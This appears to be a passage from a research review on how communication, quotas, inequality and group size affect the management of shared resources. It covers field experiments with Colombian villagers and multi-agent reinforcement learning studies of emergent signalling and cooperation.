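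Cardenas and colleagues measured restraint by comparing each harvest with the one that would have earned that player the most, given what the other seven took. When players could not talk, they held back by more than three months on average. By the end of the quota rounds, the four ordinary groups held back by only 0.39 months, which was statistically indistinguishable from pure self-interest.

A simpler explanation is that players could expect to earn more by breaking the quota. If seven players kept to one month and the eighth took eight, the eighth would earn 891 points instead of 645 and could expect to lose only 44 of them in fines. A player had a 56% chance of getting through nine rounds without an audit. Players may have obeyed at first because they learned from the quota what was best for the group, or because they overestimated the risk of a fine. They would then have seen from the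 announced totals that others were ignoring it. This explains the rise in harvests without assuming that players became less public-spirited.

The two explanations differ on whether the quota left people less restrained than before. Across all five groups, the average harvest was 4.13 months both before the quota and at the end. Earnings fell by 37 points, but fines would account for about 20 of those. The four ordinary groups did take somewhat more. Based on their earnings, and assuming everyone in a group took the same amount, their average harvest rose from about 4.4 months to about 4.8. That is a small increase among 32 people, and harvests might have risen without the quota, since no group kept playing in silence for comparison.

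The measure of restraint makes the change look larger than it was, because the fine lowered the selfish choice that harvests are compared with. When the other seven players take 34 months between them, a selfish player does best with eight months if there is no fine and with five if there is. The extra three months earn only 10 points, so even a small expected fine outweighs that gain. Players could therefore end up close to the selfish choice without changing their harvests much.

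The fine may still have crowded out some of the villagers' restraint. If they had kept all their earlier restraint and the fine had added to it, their harvests should have ended lower than before, and in four groups they did not. But the experiment gives stronger evidence that the effect of a weakly enforced quota wears off than that the quota damages people's willingness to cooperate.

### Talk and fines together

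People keep talking to their neighbours after a regulation arrives, so a government needs to know whether its rule improves on talk alone. Cardenas and colleagues suggested combining the two. *Centralized and Decentralized Management of Local Common Pool Resources* (Velez, Murphy and Stranlund, 2006) reports experiments that did so in 2004, with 300 people in three Colombian regions that depend on small-scale fishing.

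Groups of five played ten silent rounds of a fishing game in which the optimum was one unit each and the Nash equilibrium was six. They then played ten more rounds with talk, a one-unit quota, or both. Each player had a 10% chance of being inspected. The low fine, 27 pesos for each excess unit, was too small to change the equilibrium. The medium fine, 165 pesos, lowered it to five units. Harvests averaged 4.84 units in the silent rounds, and the table shows how far they fell afterwards.

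| Rules in the second ten rounds | Caribbean coast | Magdalena River | Pacific coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk | 1.82 | 2.28 | 0.98 |
| Quota with low fine | 0.69 | 1.88 | 3.47 |
| Quota with low fine, plus talk | 3.28 | 1.54 | 2.81 |
| Quota with medium fine | 1.61 | 2.12 | 2.05 |
| Quota with medium fine, plus talk | 1.17 | 2.63 | 2.83 |

Every arrangement reduced harvests in every region. On average across the three regions, talk alone reduced them least, by 1.7 units, and talk with the low fine reduced them most, by 2.5. Adding a quota to talk clearly helped in three of the six cases, made no detectable difference in one and was worse than talk alone in two, though in one of those two the difference only just approached statistical significance.

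Self-interest doesn't easily explain the low fine's effect, since a player who cared only about money would have ignored it. Velez and colleagues think it worked mainly because people learned from it what the right harvest was. But their estimates average over all ten rounds, which could hide an effect that faded, as it did in 1998. In that experiment, too, the average over all the quota rounds, 3.40 months, looked slightly better than the 3.53 months with talk.

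Velez and her colleagues suggest that players reacted to each arrangement according to what they were used to. On the Pacific coast, where the fisheries authority has a strong presence and fishers generally accept that the shrimp fishery needs rules, quotas did much better than talk. Along the Magdalena, where the authority is distant and a local fishermen's association makes and enforces its own rules, talk alone did about as well as any quota, and adding the low fine made it less effective. The Caribbean participants had little of either kind of regulation, and their results fit the pattern less well. Because the study covered only three regions, the researchers offer this explanation as a hypothesis.

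Each figure in the table also comes from only four groups of five people. The statistical model accounts for differences between individuals but not for the tendency of people who have talked to one another to harvest similar amounts, so the regional differences are probably less certain than they look.

Larger fines don't always work better. Velez and colleagues cite an experiment by Beckenkamp and Ostmann (1999) in which moderate penalties reduced overuse but high ones could increase it, perhaps because players thought them unfair.

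Something similar happened on a much larger scale when many developing countries nationalised their land and water in the 1950s and 1960s, as Ostrom recounts. Local rules about who could use a forest lost their legal standing, and the governments could not afford to monitor the resources, so in practice anyone could take what they liked. Researchers have documented the resulting damage to forests in Thailand, Nepal, India and parts of Africa. The villagers had lost the authority to enforce their own agreements, so their overuse doesn't show that they had become more selfish. In *Crowding out Citizenship*, Ostrom (2000) objects to policies that presume outside authorities must solve every such problem.

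### What villagers said to one another

Talk reduces overuse much more in some groups than in others. Lopez and Villamayor-Tomas (2017), in *Understanding the Black Box of Communication in a Common-Pool Resource Field Experiment*, analysed recordings from 15 groups that had played Cardenas's firewood game with five minutes of discussion between rounds. Some of these groups may be the ones from 1998. On average, the eight players in a group together spent 34 months in the forest when they could not talk and 27 when they could. The optimum was 8 and the equilibrium was 48. One group fell from 28 months to 9, and another from 41 to 20. In five groups the fall was too small to distinguish from chance, and two groups spent more time in the forest once they could talk.

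The same few minutes of talk can help one group a lot and another not at all. This is hard to explain if all players reason alike. Game theorists usually assume they do, as Cardenas, Ahn and Ostrom (2004) note in *Communication and Co-operation in a Common-Pool Resource Dilemma*, another field study of talk.

What people say may account for part of the difference. Lopez and Villamayor-Tomas split the discussions into 1,493 statements and coded each by its topic and its purpose. They then looked at which kinds went with smaller harvests in the same round:

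- Each statement of disapproval or criticism went with a group total about 0.7 months lower.
- Each specific proposal, such as that everyone should take one or two months, went with a total about 0.65 months lower.
- Vague proposals, such as taking less, went with slightly higher totals.
- Expressions of support or belonging made no detectable difference.

Lopez and Villamayor-Tomas conclude that their results support social norms over group identity as the explanation for why talk works. The results on proposals also agree with Pavitt's finding that vague plans do worse than specific ones. But the models explain only 12% to 16% of the variation in harvests. The recordings also do not identify the speakers, so nobody can check whether the people who scolded others kept to the plan themselves.

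Villagers also talked about their own forests and neighbours in 100 of the statements. Harvests were higher when they did so only to inform the others. The researchers do not say why, but describing what people really do in the forest may remind players how often people overuse it.

Talk also seems to work only when people can reply. In the field experiment in *Communication networks in common-pool resource games* (Mantilla, 2015), participants could send non-binding suggestions only to the players they were connected to. When the network was centralised, selfish suggestions caused a lasting drop in earnings. Cooperative suggestions had no effect or made things slightly worse, which Mantilla attributes to their limited credibility. One-way messages worked much better among the students in Jena, so one sender's proposal may not be enough where people have reasons to doubt the sender.

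Talk does not guarantee success, even among people who know each other. For *Taking experiments to the field in indigenous communities*, Ghate, Ghate and Ostrom (2013) ran a commons game in eight Indian communities with long traditions of shared norms and mutual trust. Each group of five played ten rounds in silence and then a game in which its members could talk before each round. According to Lopez and Villamayor-Tomas, talk made earnings more equal, but its effect varied from group to group.

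### Does the game predict how people treat the real resource?

Several studies suggest that people who cooperate more in experiments also cooperate more in managing a shared resource. Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011), in *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience*, compared fishermen's choices in experiments with how they fished. Those who cooperated more in a public-goods game, and those who were more patient, exploited the shared fishing ground less. Cavalcanti and Leibbrandt (2017) found that fishermen who contributed more in such a game also said they were more likely to denounce others who broke the rules, though they may not do so in practice.

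Lopez and Villamayor-Tomas describe two studies that compare whole groups. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) found that, among 49 Ethiopian forest groups, those with more conditional cooperators had more productive forests and were more likely to organise patrols. In Chile, Gelcich and colleagues (2013) found that fishermen who belonged to unions cooperated more in the game than non-members, and that members of successful unions cooperated more than members of struggling ones.

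Other researchers found no such link. The Ache of Paraguay traditionally share their food, but Hill and Gurven (2004) found that this generosity did not carry over into social dilemma games. Gurven and Winking (2008) reached the same conclusion about the Tsimane of Bolivia. An anonymous game for money may not remind people of sharing meat with relatives, whereas a game about fishing probably reminds fishermen of their work.

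Even where behaviour in the game is linked to behaviour in real life, people's real-life experience may be shaping how they play. Cárdenas and Ostrom (2004) found that players' past experience and their view of outside regulation influenced whether they cooperated. People who share a well-run forest could learn to trust their neighbours and bring that trust to the experiment.

When players could not talk, they harvested about the same amount in all three Colombian fishing regions, although one region had a working fishermen's association, another had active regulators and the third had little of either. Harvests differed between regions only when players could talk or faced a quota. A game without communication may therefore miss much of what distinguishes a well-managed fishery from a badly managed one.

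These comparisons concern how people behave without talk, or how their background shapes their choices. They do not test whether a group that harvests less in the game after five minutes of discussion would also harvest less in the forest, where nobody arranges the meeting or announces the total harvest. Researchers could test that by measuring how much talk helps each village in the game, then comparing the condition of the villages' forests over the following years.

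## When do negotiated agreements fail among people?

In the token-game experiments described so far, the players were interchangeable. They had the same number of tokens, chose at the same time and earned the same from the same choice, so "everyone puts in five" was an obvious and fair plan. Real resource users are seldom so alike. One fisher owns a trawler and another a canoe, or one farmer's field lies at the top of the canal and another's at the bottom. Groups can also be much larger, and two hundred villagers cannot all talk face to face. These conditions give people more to argue about or make broken promises harder to spot.

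### Users with unequal means

Hackett, Schlager and Walker (1994), in *The role of communication in resolving commons dilemmas*, gave some players more tokens than others. In the design that Buckley and colleagues list, four members of each group had 8 tokens a round and the other four had 24. They played ten rounds in silence and ten with discussion. The group optimum was 56 tokens in total. In the Nash equilibrium, the players with 8 tokens put in all of them and the players with 24 put in 16 each, for a total of 96.

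The earlier payoff rule fits these totals if the first token in the resource earns almost 33 cents instead of 23. Each token then earns 28 − 0.25X cents more than it would privately, which is 14 cents at the optimum and 4 at the equilibrium. The table compares earnings from four ways of dividing the same 56 tokens, in cents per round beyond the private return.

| Rule | Small user puts in | Large user puts in | Small user earns | Large user earns |
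|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Equal quotas | 7 | 7 | 98 | 98 |
| In proportion to past harvests | 4.7 | 9.3 | 65 | 131 |
| In proportion to tokens held | 3.5 | 10.5 | 49 | 147 |
| Everyone cuts 5 tokens | 3 | 11 | 42 | 154 |

Every agreement in the table more than doubles the group's net yield, from 384 cents to 784, and leaves all eight players better off than no agreement. But the small users like equal quotas best and the large users like them least. Moving from equal quotas to equal cuts transfers 56 cents a round from each small user to a large one. Each rule can also be defended as fair. Schlager and Blomquist, in *Resolving Common Pool Resource Dilemmas and Heterogeneities Among Resource Users*, expect people who have invested heavily in harvesting equipment to ask for quotas that recognise the investment.

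Haggling over shares can also keep a group from finding the plan that yields the most in total. Schlager and Blomquist take this point from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who calls it the negotiator's dilemma. A group can only find a good plan if its members are honest about what they know, but a member who wants a large share does better by withholding information. For example, a fisher who admits that he could get by on 4 tonnes helps the group plan, but he will probably get a quota of 4 tonnes as a result.

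Despite this, once the unequal groups could talk, they devised rules for sharing the resource and harvested close to the best total. However, their game may have been an easier one. At its optimum, players leave 56% of their tokens out of the resource, about the same as the 55% in the 10-token game, where talk worked almost perfectly. In the 25-token game, where talk worked less well, the figure is 82%. Unequal groups with that much unused capacity might have found their agreement much harder to keep.

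The choice of rule also affects how strongly each user is tempted to break it. Under equal quotas, a large user who puts in all 24 tokens while the others keep the agreement gains 136 cents, while a small user can gain only 12 because they have just one more token to put in. If quotas are proportional to tokens held, the large user gains 108 cents and the small user 54. Equal quotas therefore tempt large users, who can do the most damage, more than proportional quotas do, which gives a group a practical reason to allow them somewhat more.

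Hackett and colleagues warn that conflict over shares can cause self-governance to fail. They varied how players got their tokens. Some groups received them at random and knew what everybody had. In others, players bid at auction for the large endowments, and someone who has paid for 24 tokens may feel entitled to use more of them. In a third version, players had incomplete information, and some knew more than others. Players can't easily judge whether a quota is fair if they don't know how much the other members could harvest.

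Partners in other ventures also tend to drop the equal split when they differ. George Auld surveyed 1,264 American medical practices in 1986. Income was divided equally in 36% of the practices whose doctors all had the same speciality, but in only 4% of those that mixed specialities. The following year, surgeons earned more than twice as much an hour as paediatricians.

Some unequal groups reach an agreement that earns them less than they could have earned. *Normative conflict and the limits of self-governance* describes a contribution game in which people could talk and reward one another. Groups of equals earned the maximum. Nearly all the unequal groups also agreed on how much each member should contribute, but most of them put equality ahead of total earnings or compromised between the two, even though they could have used rewards to compensate whoever came off worse. The same can happen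 in a commons. If the small users in the example had only 5 tokens each, a strict equal quota would cap the group's harvest at 40 tokens and its net yield at 92% of the maximum.

Inequality does more harm when a group has to prevent a disaster. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, gave group members unequal sums of money and asked them to reach a fixed target through successive contributions. If they fell short, they had a 50% chance of losing their remaining money. Inequality made groups less likely to reach the target, and communication greatly improved their chances.

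Members with unequal wealth have to discuss how much each should pay, as an invented example shows. Suppose three people have $40 each, three have $16, and together they must raise $60. If the group fails, members who paid nothing keep half their money on average, which is $20 for the richer and $8 for the poorer. If everyone pays $10, the group succeeds but the poorer members keep only $6, so they would do better to pay nothing and let it fail. If the richer members pay $16 and the poorer $4, they keep $24 and $12, and both do better than if the group fails. This also shrinks the gap between them from $24 to $12. Tavoni and colleagues saw something similar in their successful groups, which tended to eliminate inequality as the game went on, with rich players signalling early that they were willing to pay more.

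Evidence from real commons on the effects of inequality is mixed. Varughese and Ostrom compared 18 groups of forest users in Nepal and found no relationship between differences in wealth and successful collective action. Lam found that income differences among irrigators did not significantly affect how well their systems ran. But in Cardenas's Colombian games, groups with richer households, or larger wealth differences between households, cooperated less than other groups once they could talk. Pranab Bardhan and Jeff Dayton-Johnson, in a chapter of the book that Dietz and colleagues edited, point out that most research on community irrigation covers one or two systems at a time. It is hard to generalise about inequality from so few cases.

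### Users who take first

Farmers at the top of a canal, often called head-enders, can take what they want before any water reaches the tail-enders at the bottom. Schlager and Blomquist note that head-enders may refuse to limit their use or to help maintain the canal. Head-enders have little reason to keep a promise to leave water for others unless the tail-enders have something the head-enders need.

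Downstream farmers can often bargain with their labour. Suppose an upstream farmer and a downstream farmer share a canal that needs clearing before every season. Each can spend ten days clearing it or earn $2 a day elsewhere. A day of clearing brings 3 units of water, and each unit grows $1 worth of crops. If both work, the canal carries 60 units, and the upstream farmer can take all of them. If the downstream farmer expects this, he will earn $20 elsewhere instead, and the upstream farmer will clear the canal alone and get 30 units.

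An agreement that gives the tail-ender between 20 and 30 units makes both better off, but the head-ender has to be willing to keep it after the work is done. Suppose they agree that the head-ender takes 35 units and leaves 25, and that the tail-ender will never help again if the promise is broken. By taking everything, the head-ender would gain $25 once but lose $5 in every later season, so keeping the agreement pays only if the probability of another season is at least 25/30, or 0.83. If the head-ender takes 40 units and leaves 20, the required probability falls to 0.67. An equal split cannot last in this example because the head-ender gets 30 units even without help, so the tail-ender has to accept a smaller share for the agreement to hold.

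The tail-ender's position improves if clearing the canal is too big a job for one person. If no water flows unless both farmers work, a head-ender who cheats ends up working elsewhere for $20 a season, and an equal split holds as long as the probability of another season is at least 0.75. If a concrete lining means the canal no longer needs clearing, the tail-ender has no needed labor to withhold. Ostrom and Gardner made this argument about farmer-run irrigation in Nepal in 1993, and warned that permanent headworks, which outside donors often pay for, can weaken the tail-enders' bargaining position.

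Janssen, John Anderies and Cardenas built the same dependence into irrigation games, which they ran in a laboratory in Arizona and in villages in Colombia and Thailand. Players first decided how much to invest in the shared canal and then took water in order, starting upstream. Upstream players took larger shares, and downstream players tolerated this until the shares became too unequal. Then the downstream players stopped investing, which left less water for everyone. Groups succeeded only when upstream players restrained themselves.

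Agreements can fail when the weaker party cannot put pressure on the stronger one by withdrawing cooperation. In Colorado, the law gives priority to whoever holds the older right to a river's water. Schlager and Blomquist observe that a senior user there may refuse to cooperate with junior users because the law protects the senior user's supply whatever the junior users do. Talking can still help users find a plan that produces more in total, but if the plan leaves the senior user worse off, someone has to offer compensation.

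### Groups that cannot easily talk or watch

Outside the laboratory, people give up working time to attend meetings, and fishers attend their fisheries council's meetings less often the further away they live. Janssen, Tyson and Lee (2014), in *The effect of constrained communication and limited information*, added this tradeoff between working and meeting to the game where players gather regrowing tokens on a grid.

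They recruited 44 groups of five students. Each group played six four-minute periods, three with a chat box and three without. Some groups could chat freely for four minutes before each harvest. Others could chat only during the harvest and gathered nothing while they typed. In half of the conditions, players could see the whole grid. In the rest, they could see only tokens and players within six cells, and messages sent during the harvest reached only the players in view.

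The experimenters estimated that a group could gather at most about 665 tokens a period. Five groups that saw the whole grid averaged 271 over three silent periods and 480 once they could chat freely, a rise of 77%. Costly chat also helped, but less. All 12 groups that received it after three silent periods improved, by 4% to 61%, with an average of 22%. Groups with costly chat sent about 11 messages a period, compared with about 54 for groups with free chat at the same stage.

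A few messages can be enough. The group that gained 61% sent only 14, mostly pleas to share and to wait for the tokens to grow back. Janssen and colleagues suggest that such messages are convincing partly because players give up tokens when they stop harvesting to type.

Agreements reached through chat tended to weaken when groups could no longer talk. Groups that could chat only in the first three periods gathered significantly less afterwards. Of the ten groups that had paid to talk, nine gathered less, by between 2% and 23%. Groups that had talked freely and seen the whole grid also gathered less than before, but still more than groups that had never talked.

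Limiting what players could see did not make a statistically significant difference on its own. It may have weakened free chat, which added about 84 tokens a period when players saw everything but only 23, a statistically insignificant increase, when they did not. With only four to seven groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Five players on one small grid also meet fairly often, even when their view is limited.

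Cheating is harder to detect in a larger group. In the token game, everybody sees the exact total and can tell 44 tokens from 36. But suppose fishers agree to catch 5 tonnes each, and each catch varies with weather and luck, with a standard deviation of about 1 tonne. The group sees only the total and complains when it is more than two standard deviations too high, so that it rarely accuses honest people. If one member takes 3 tonnes too many, a larger group is less likely to notice, because its total varies more by chance.

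| Fishers in the group | Normal variation in the total (tonnes) | Chance that the group notices the cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 31% |
| 8 | 2.8 | 17% |
| 100 | 10 | 4% |

Even in the group of four, the others would miss the cheat more often than not, and in a group of a hundred they would hardly ever notice. Breaches are also more frequent in a large group. If each person breaks the agreement 5% of the time, as in Ostrom's 10-token groups, somebody in a group of a hundred does so in practically every round. Members cannot treat such breaches as exceptional, and if they stopped cooperating after the first one, cooperation would end almost at once.

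Balliet's finding that talk helps larger groups more need not contradict this, though it seems to, partly because his measure compares talking groups with silent ones. In theory, silent groups in the token game earn a smaller share of the maximum as they grow, so talk has more room to improve a larger group's result, even if that group ends up further from the optimum. Laboratory groups are also small compared with the groups that share a fishery. Among the commons experiments that Buckley and colleagues list, the largest group had twelve members and most had between five and eight, so these studies cannot show what talk does in a group too large for everyone to speak.

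Large groups in the field often avoid this problem by agreeing on rules that are easy to check. Janssen and colleagues give three examples. Lobster fishers in Maine divide a bay into permanent spots, and anyone who finds another person's pot in their spot may challenge its owner. Irrigators open their gates in a fixed order at fixed times, so a farmer whose water fails to arrive knows that someone has taken more than their share and roughly where to look. In some Alpine villages, households cut an agreed number of trees on a set date, stack the wood in roughly equal piles and draw lots for them. Cutting a tree on any other day breaks the rule, so villagers can spot a violation without measuring anything.

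With rules like these, each user has to watch only a neighbour or a date, so group size matters much less. The rules still depend on everyone caring about being caught. *Heterogeneity is not necessarily bad*, a text from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), gives an example from Japan's Chiba prefecture, where small-scale fishers learn as children that catching young fish endangers the stock, and a fisher who does it gets a bad name. The industrial companies that fished the same mackerel took fish of every size. Their catches eventually depleted the stock from the Izu islands, south of Tokyo, to the waters off Hokkaido in the north, and the small-scale fishers suffered great hardship.

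## What happens when reinforcement learners can send messages?

The people in these experiments already shared a language, and most felt bound by their promises. A reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error to raise its own reward, starts with neither a language nor a sense of obligation. If messages help such programs preserve a shared resource, communication can work without that sense of obligation. In early experiments, from 2018, selfish learners could send messages without penalty but made little use of them unless researchers changed the rewards.

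### How a learner gets a message channel

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou et al., 2018) trained groups of five agents in two simple video games. In Harvest, agents walk around a grid and collect apples worth one point each. Apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, so a group that picks too quickly ends up with none. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a river, which makes it a public-goods game. Agents in both games can also fire a beam that takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from anyone it hits.

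Each agent is a separate neural network. Its input is a picture of the part of the grid around it, and its output is a probability for each possible move. The training program makes a move more likely if it led to more points than the network expected, and less likely if it led to fewer. Adding a message channel takes four steps:

1. The researchers give the network a second output, with a probability for each of a few symbols. The best-performing agents had seven symbols in Harvest and nine in Cleanup.
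2. At every time step, each agent picks a symbol as well as a move.
3. The program joins the five symbols together and feeds them to the agents as an extra input at the next time step.
4. After the agents have played for a while, the program adjusts the symbol output by the same rule as the moves, so symbols that preceded higher rewards become more likely.

The symbols have no meaning at first. They cost nothing and don't affect how apples grow, so they are cheap talk.

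### Why selfish learners ignore the channel

An untrained network picks its symbols more or less at random. A listener that reacts to random symbols earns no more than one that ignores them, and usually less, so training teaches it to ignore them. Once the listeners have stopped reacting, a sender earns the same whichever symbol it picks, so training does not push it to make its symbols informative. The agents have reached a babbling equilibrium without any of them reasoning about the game.

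A symbol might still acquire a meaning by accident, but in a commons the users' conflicting interests tend to destroy that meaning. Suppose every player in the token game puts in 8 tokens except one, which happens to send symbol A when it puts in 4 and symbol B when it puts in 12. If one listener learns the pattern, its best reply is 10 tokens after A and 6 after B. The sender then benefits from sending B however many tokens it plans to put in. If it puts in 8, for example, it earns 4 cents more than usual by sending B and 4 cents less by sending A. Training therefore pushes it to send B every round. B then no longer carries any information, so the listener goes back to ignoring it.

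Language models avoid the first of these difficulties because they can already interpret "I'll take four" when they enter a game. But they can still gain by misleading one another.

### Selfish and prosocial negotiators

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, tested how much the agents' interests matter. Two agents had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each knew how much it valued each item but not the other's values. They took turns making offers, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest offer. If they didn't agree within the turn limit, which ranged from 4 to 10 turns, neither got anything.

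Some pairs could see each other's offers, which became binding once accepted. Others could send non-binding strings of arbitrary symbols, but their offers stayed hidden. The remaining pairs had both channels or neither. During training, selfish agents earned reward for the value of their own items, and "prosocial" agents for the total value that both received. The table shows each pair's combined reward as a share of the highest possible.

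| What the agents could exchange | Selfish pairs | Prosocial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 95% |
| Free symbols | 75% | 99% |
| Free symbols and binding offers | 87% | 92% |

Free symbols did not help the selfish pairs. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol, and each agent tried to take all the items on every turn. To check whether the messages contained anything useful, Cao and her colleagues trained another program to guess the agents' private values from them. Blind guessing would be right 20% of the time. With the selfish agents' messages, the program was right 21% of the time about the first agent and 25% about the second. With the prosocial agents' messages, it was right 26% of the time about the first agent and 81% about the second. In the prosocial pairs, the second agent reported its values and the first worked out the best split.

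Cao and colleagues' evidence supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge. The prosocial agents had identical interests, so they were not in a social dilemma, and Crawford and Sobel's theory already predicts that talk can work between such players. The selfish agents played each game as a one-off, with no memory of earlier games. Cao and colleagues suspect that repeated play would give selfish agents a reason to make their messages match their offers, since a partner could punish a lie later. Selfish agents also did much better when they could make binding offers, which suggests that they could bargain but lacked a credible way to commit.

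In another experiment, the researchers trained one agent with a community of ten partners, some selfish and some prosocial. When only one of the ten was prosocial, a selfish agent that moved first and could exchange only offers earned 81% of its maximum reward from that partner, or 96% if it could tell its partners apart. Recognising the prosocial partner helped the agent take more from it, whereas the Amsterdam students cooperated more easily when they could recognise cooperative partners.

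### Rewarding agents for influencing others

Jaques and colleagues tried to fix the sender's side of the problem by rewarding agents whose messages changed what others did. The reward that trains agent k's choice of symbol is

r = αe + βc

where e is the ordinary reward from the game, c is the influence reward, and α and β are weights that the researchers choose. The influence reward adds up agent k's effect on every other agent j:

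c = Σ D[ p(aⱼ | mₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

- aⱼ is the listener's next move, mₖ is the symbol that agent k has just sent, and sⱼ is what the listener sees of the game.
- p(aⱼ | mₖ, sⱼ) gives the listener's probabilities for each move after receiving that symbol.
- p(aⱼ | sⱼ) gives the listener's average probabilities over all the symbols that agent k might have sent, with likelier symbols counting for more.
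- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the first set of probabilities is from the second. It is zero if they are the same.

Suppose agent k sends messages A and B equally often. A listener next to an apple picks it with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B, or 0.5 on average. Agent k then earns an influence reward of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, for sending A. If the listener picks the apple with probability 0.5 after either message, the influence reward is zero.

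The influence reward trains only the choice of symbols. Agents still learn their moves from the game's reward, so a listener has no reason to react to a symbol unless reacting earns it more apples. Jaques and colleagues therefore expected senders to gain influence only by sending useful information. The table shows the combined reward of the five agents at the end of training. Its last row gives results for an earlier method by Hughes and colleagues that penalises agents when their rewards differ too much from the rest of the group's.

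| Training method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, no channel | 89 | 485 |
| Message channel with influence reward | 166 | 951 |
| Influence reward for moves, no channel | 190 | 1,073 |
| Penalty for unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |

In both games, agents with the channel and the influence reward earned almost twice as much as ordinary selfish learners. Agents whose channel was trained only on the game's reward did worse for most of training. In Cleanup, the best value of α, the weight on the game's reward, was zero, so the most successful senders chose their symbols only to influence others.

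The message channel seems to have mattered less than the influence reward. Agents did slightly better when the researchers rewarded them for influencing others through their moves, without any symbols. In one Cleanup game, an agent trained this way walked only toward apples and otherwise stood still, so another agent that could not see that far could tell from the movement that apples had appeared. The comparison with symbols isn't exact, however, because the researchers divided these agents into those that influenced and those that were influenced, whereas every agent could send symbols.

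Jaques and colleagues also left out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. The group scored very highly in those runs because four agents put less pressure on the apples than five. The exclusion is reasonable, but those runs show that a group's total reward can rise for reasons unrelated to cooperation. The influence method still scored higher when they also weighted the totals by how equally the agents shared the reward.

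The symbols mostly reflected what the sender was doing, which makes them closer to stated intentions than to agreements. Agents had no obvious way to use them to propose or accept a quota. Harvest rewards agents for spreading out as well as for leaving apples to regrow, so the higher scores don't show how much of the improvement came from restraint.

### Signalling without listening

An agent can send meaningful messages that no other agent uses. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, therefore separate two kinds of behaviour. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, and positive listening if it behaves differently when it receives a message than when it receives a blank one.

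When Lowe and colleagues trained agents on simple two-player games with a communication channel, they found agents whose symbols predicted their own next moves but had no effect on the other player. They describe this as a by-product of the task and of how they built the agents. If the same layers of a network feed both its moves and its symbols, whatever makes a move more likely can also make a particular symbol more likely, even if the symbol achieves nothing. A researcher who saw that an agent always sent the same symbol before picking an apple could easily mistake this for communication.

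*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) points out that even positive listening is a weak standard, since any change in behaviour counts. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) uses a looser definition, which also counts an agent that processes a message and then disregards it. Messages help preserve a shared resource only if they make some agent harvest less, or at a better time or place, and neither definition requires this.

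Higher rewards also do not prove that agents use their messages. Lowe and colleagues accept that if adding a channel really does raise rewards, agents must be using it in some way. But researchers often compare training methods that differ in other respects, and one method may simply teach agents to move better. Chance also affects rewards. Jaques and colleagues, for example, searched for the settings that worked best, then ran each method with five random starting points.

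A more direct test is to change the message and keep everything else the same. Lowe and colleagues propose a measure of this kind called the causal influence of communication. The researcher puts a trained agent in a particular situation, tries each possible message in turn, and measures how much the probabilities of the agent's next moves change. The influence reward uses nearly the same measure, but to train agents rather than to examine them after training.

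Researchers could instead count how often each message comes before each reply, but this can miss listening altogether. Suppose one agent always says truthfully which of two moves it will make, and the other uses every message to choose its best reply. If the payoffs change at random each round, each of the two possible replies is best about half the time after either message, so over many rounds the messages and replies look unrelated. Jaques and colleagues used this kind of count when they reported that agents trained without the influence reward showed almost no coordination through messages, so they may have missed some listening that depended on the situation.

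They also found that agents whose behaviour changed more in response to messages tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits their view that the messages contained useful information. However, the correlations come from comparing runs with different settings, and settings that help agents learn might make them both respond more to messages and earn more.

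### Four valves on one water supply

Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020), in *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, studied learners that control a shared water supply. Four agents draw from the same treatment plant, and each operates a valve on a pipe to a different part of the economy, such as farming or industry. Agents earn more when they deliver more water. The plant starts with 0.5 units of water and gains a fixed amount at each time step, and the game ends if it runs dry.

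In the main test, the plant gained 0.055 units per step and each open valve released 0.025. If all four valves stayed open, the plant would run dry after about 11 of the 100 steps. For the plant to last all 100 steps, the agents had to keep their valves closed about 40% of the time on average. Pretorius and colleagues counted an agent as cooperating if it kept its valve closed more than 35% of the time, and as defecting if less than 25%. They mixed cooperating and defecting agents and looked for combinations in which no agent would gain by switching.

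They compared seven training systems. In one, the agents learned alone. In three, neighbouring agents shared information about what they saw or had learned but could not send messages. In the other three, agents learned to send messages made of numbers instead of separate symbols. The training program can calculate how a small change in such a message would have affected the listener's performance and correct the sender's network accordingly. This gets around the problem of random messages that nobody heeds, because the sender learns what to say from the listener's mistakes.

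Pretorius and colleagues also varied the weight each agent gave to its neighbours' rewards. At 0, only its own reward counted, and at 1, a neighbour's reward counted as much as its own.

| Weight on neighbours' rewards | Four systems without messages | Three systems with learned messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Three never produced a group in which all four agents cooperated | Two had an equilibrium in which all four cooperated, with the best payoffs for each agent and the group |
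| 0.1 | All still gave agents some reason to defect | One gave agents no reason to defect |
| 1 | Three earned most with a mix of cooperators and defectors | All three earned most when everyone cooperated |

The systems with messages generally did better, even when agents cared only about themselves, but most of their equilibria were still inefficient or unequal. The system that removed the temptation to defect at a weight of 0.1 was not one of the two that worked best at a weight of 0. The fourth system without messages, in which agents combined their estimates of future rewards, behaved much like the systems with messages. Sharing what agents learn during training may therefore matter as much as letting them send messages.

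The labels are also rough. If all four agents closed their valves exactly 35% of the time, they would just miss the definition of cooperation, yet the plant would run dry after 50 steps. Pretorius and colleagues add that some of their payoff estimates are unreliable because the underlying games varied so little.

### A signal that nobody sends

Agents can also coordinate without exchanging messages if they all see the same repeating signal. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) gave groups of up to 64 fishing agents a number that changed in a fixed cycle, such as 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2 and so on. The number had nothing to do with the fish. Each agent saw only this number, its own last fishing effort and its last reward, not the fish stock or the other agents.

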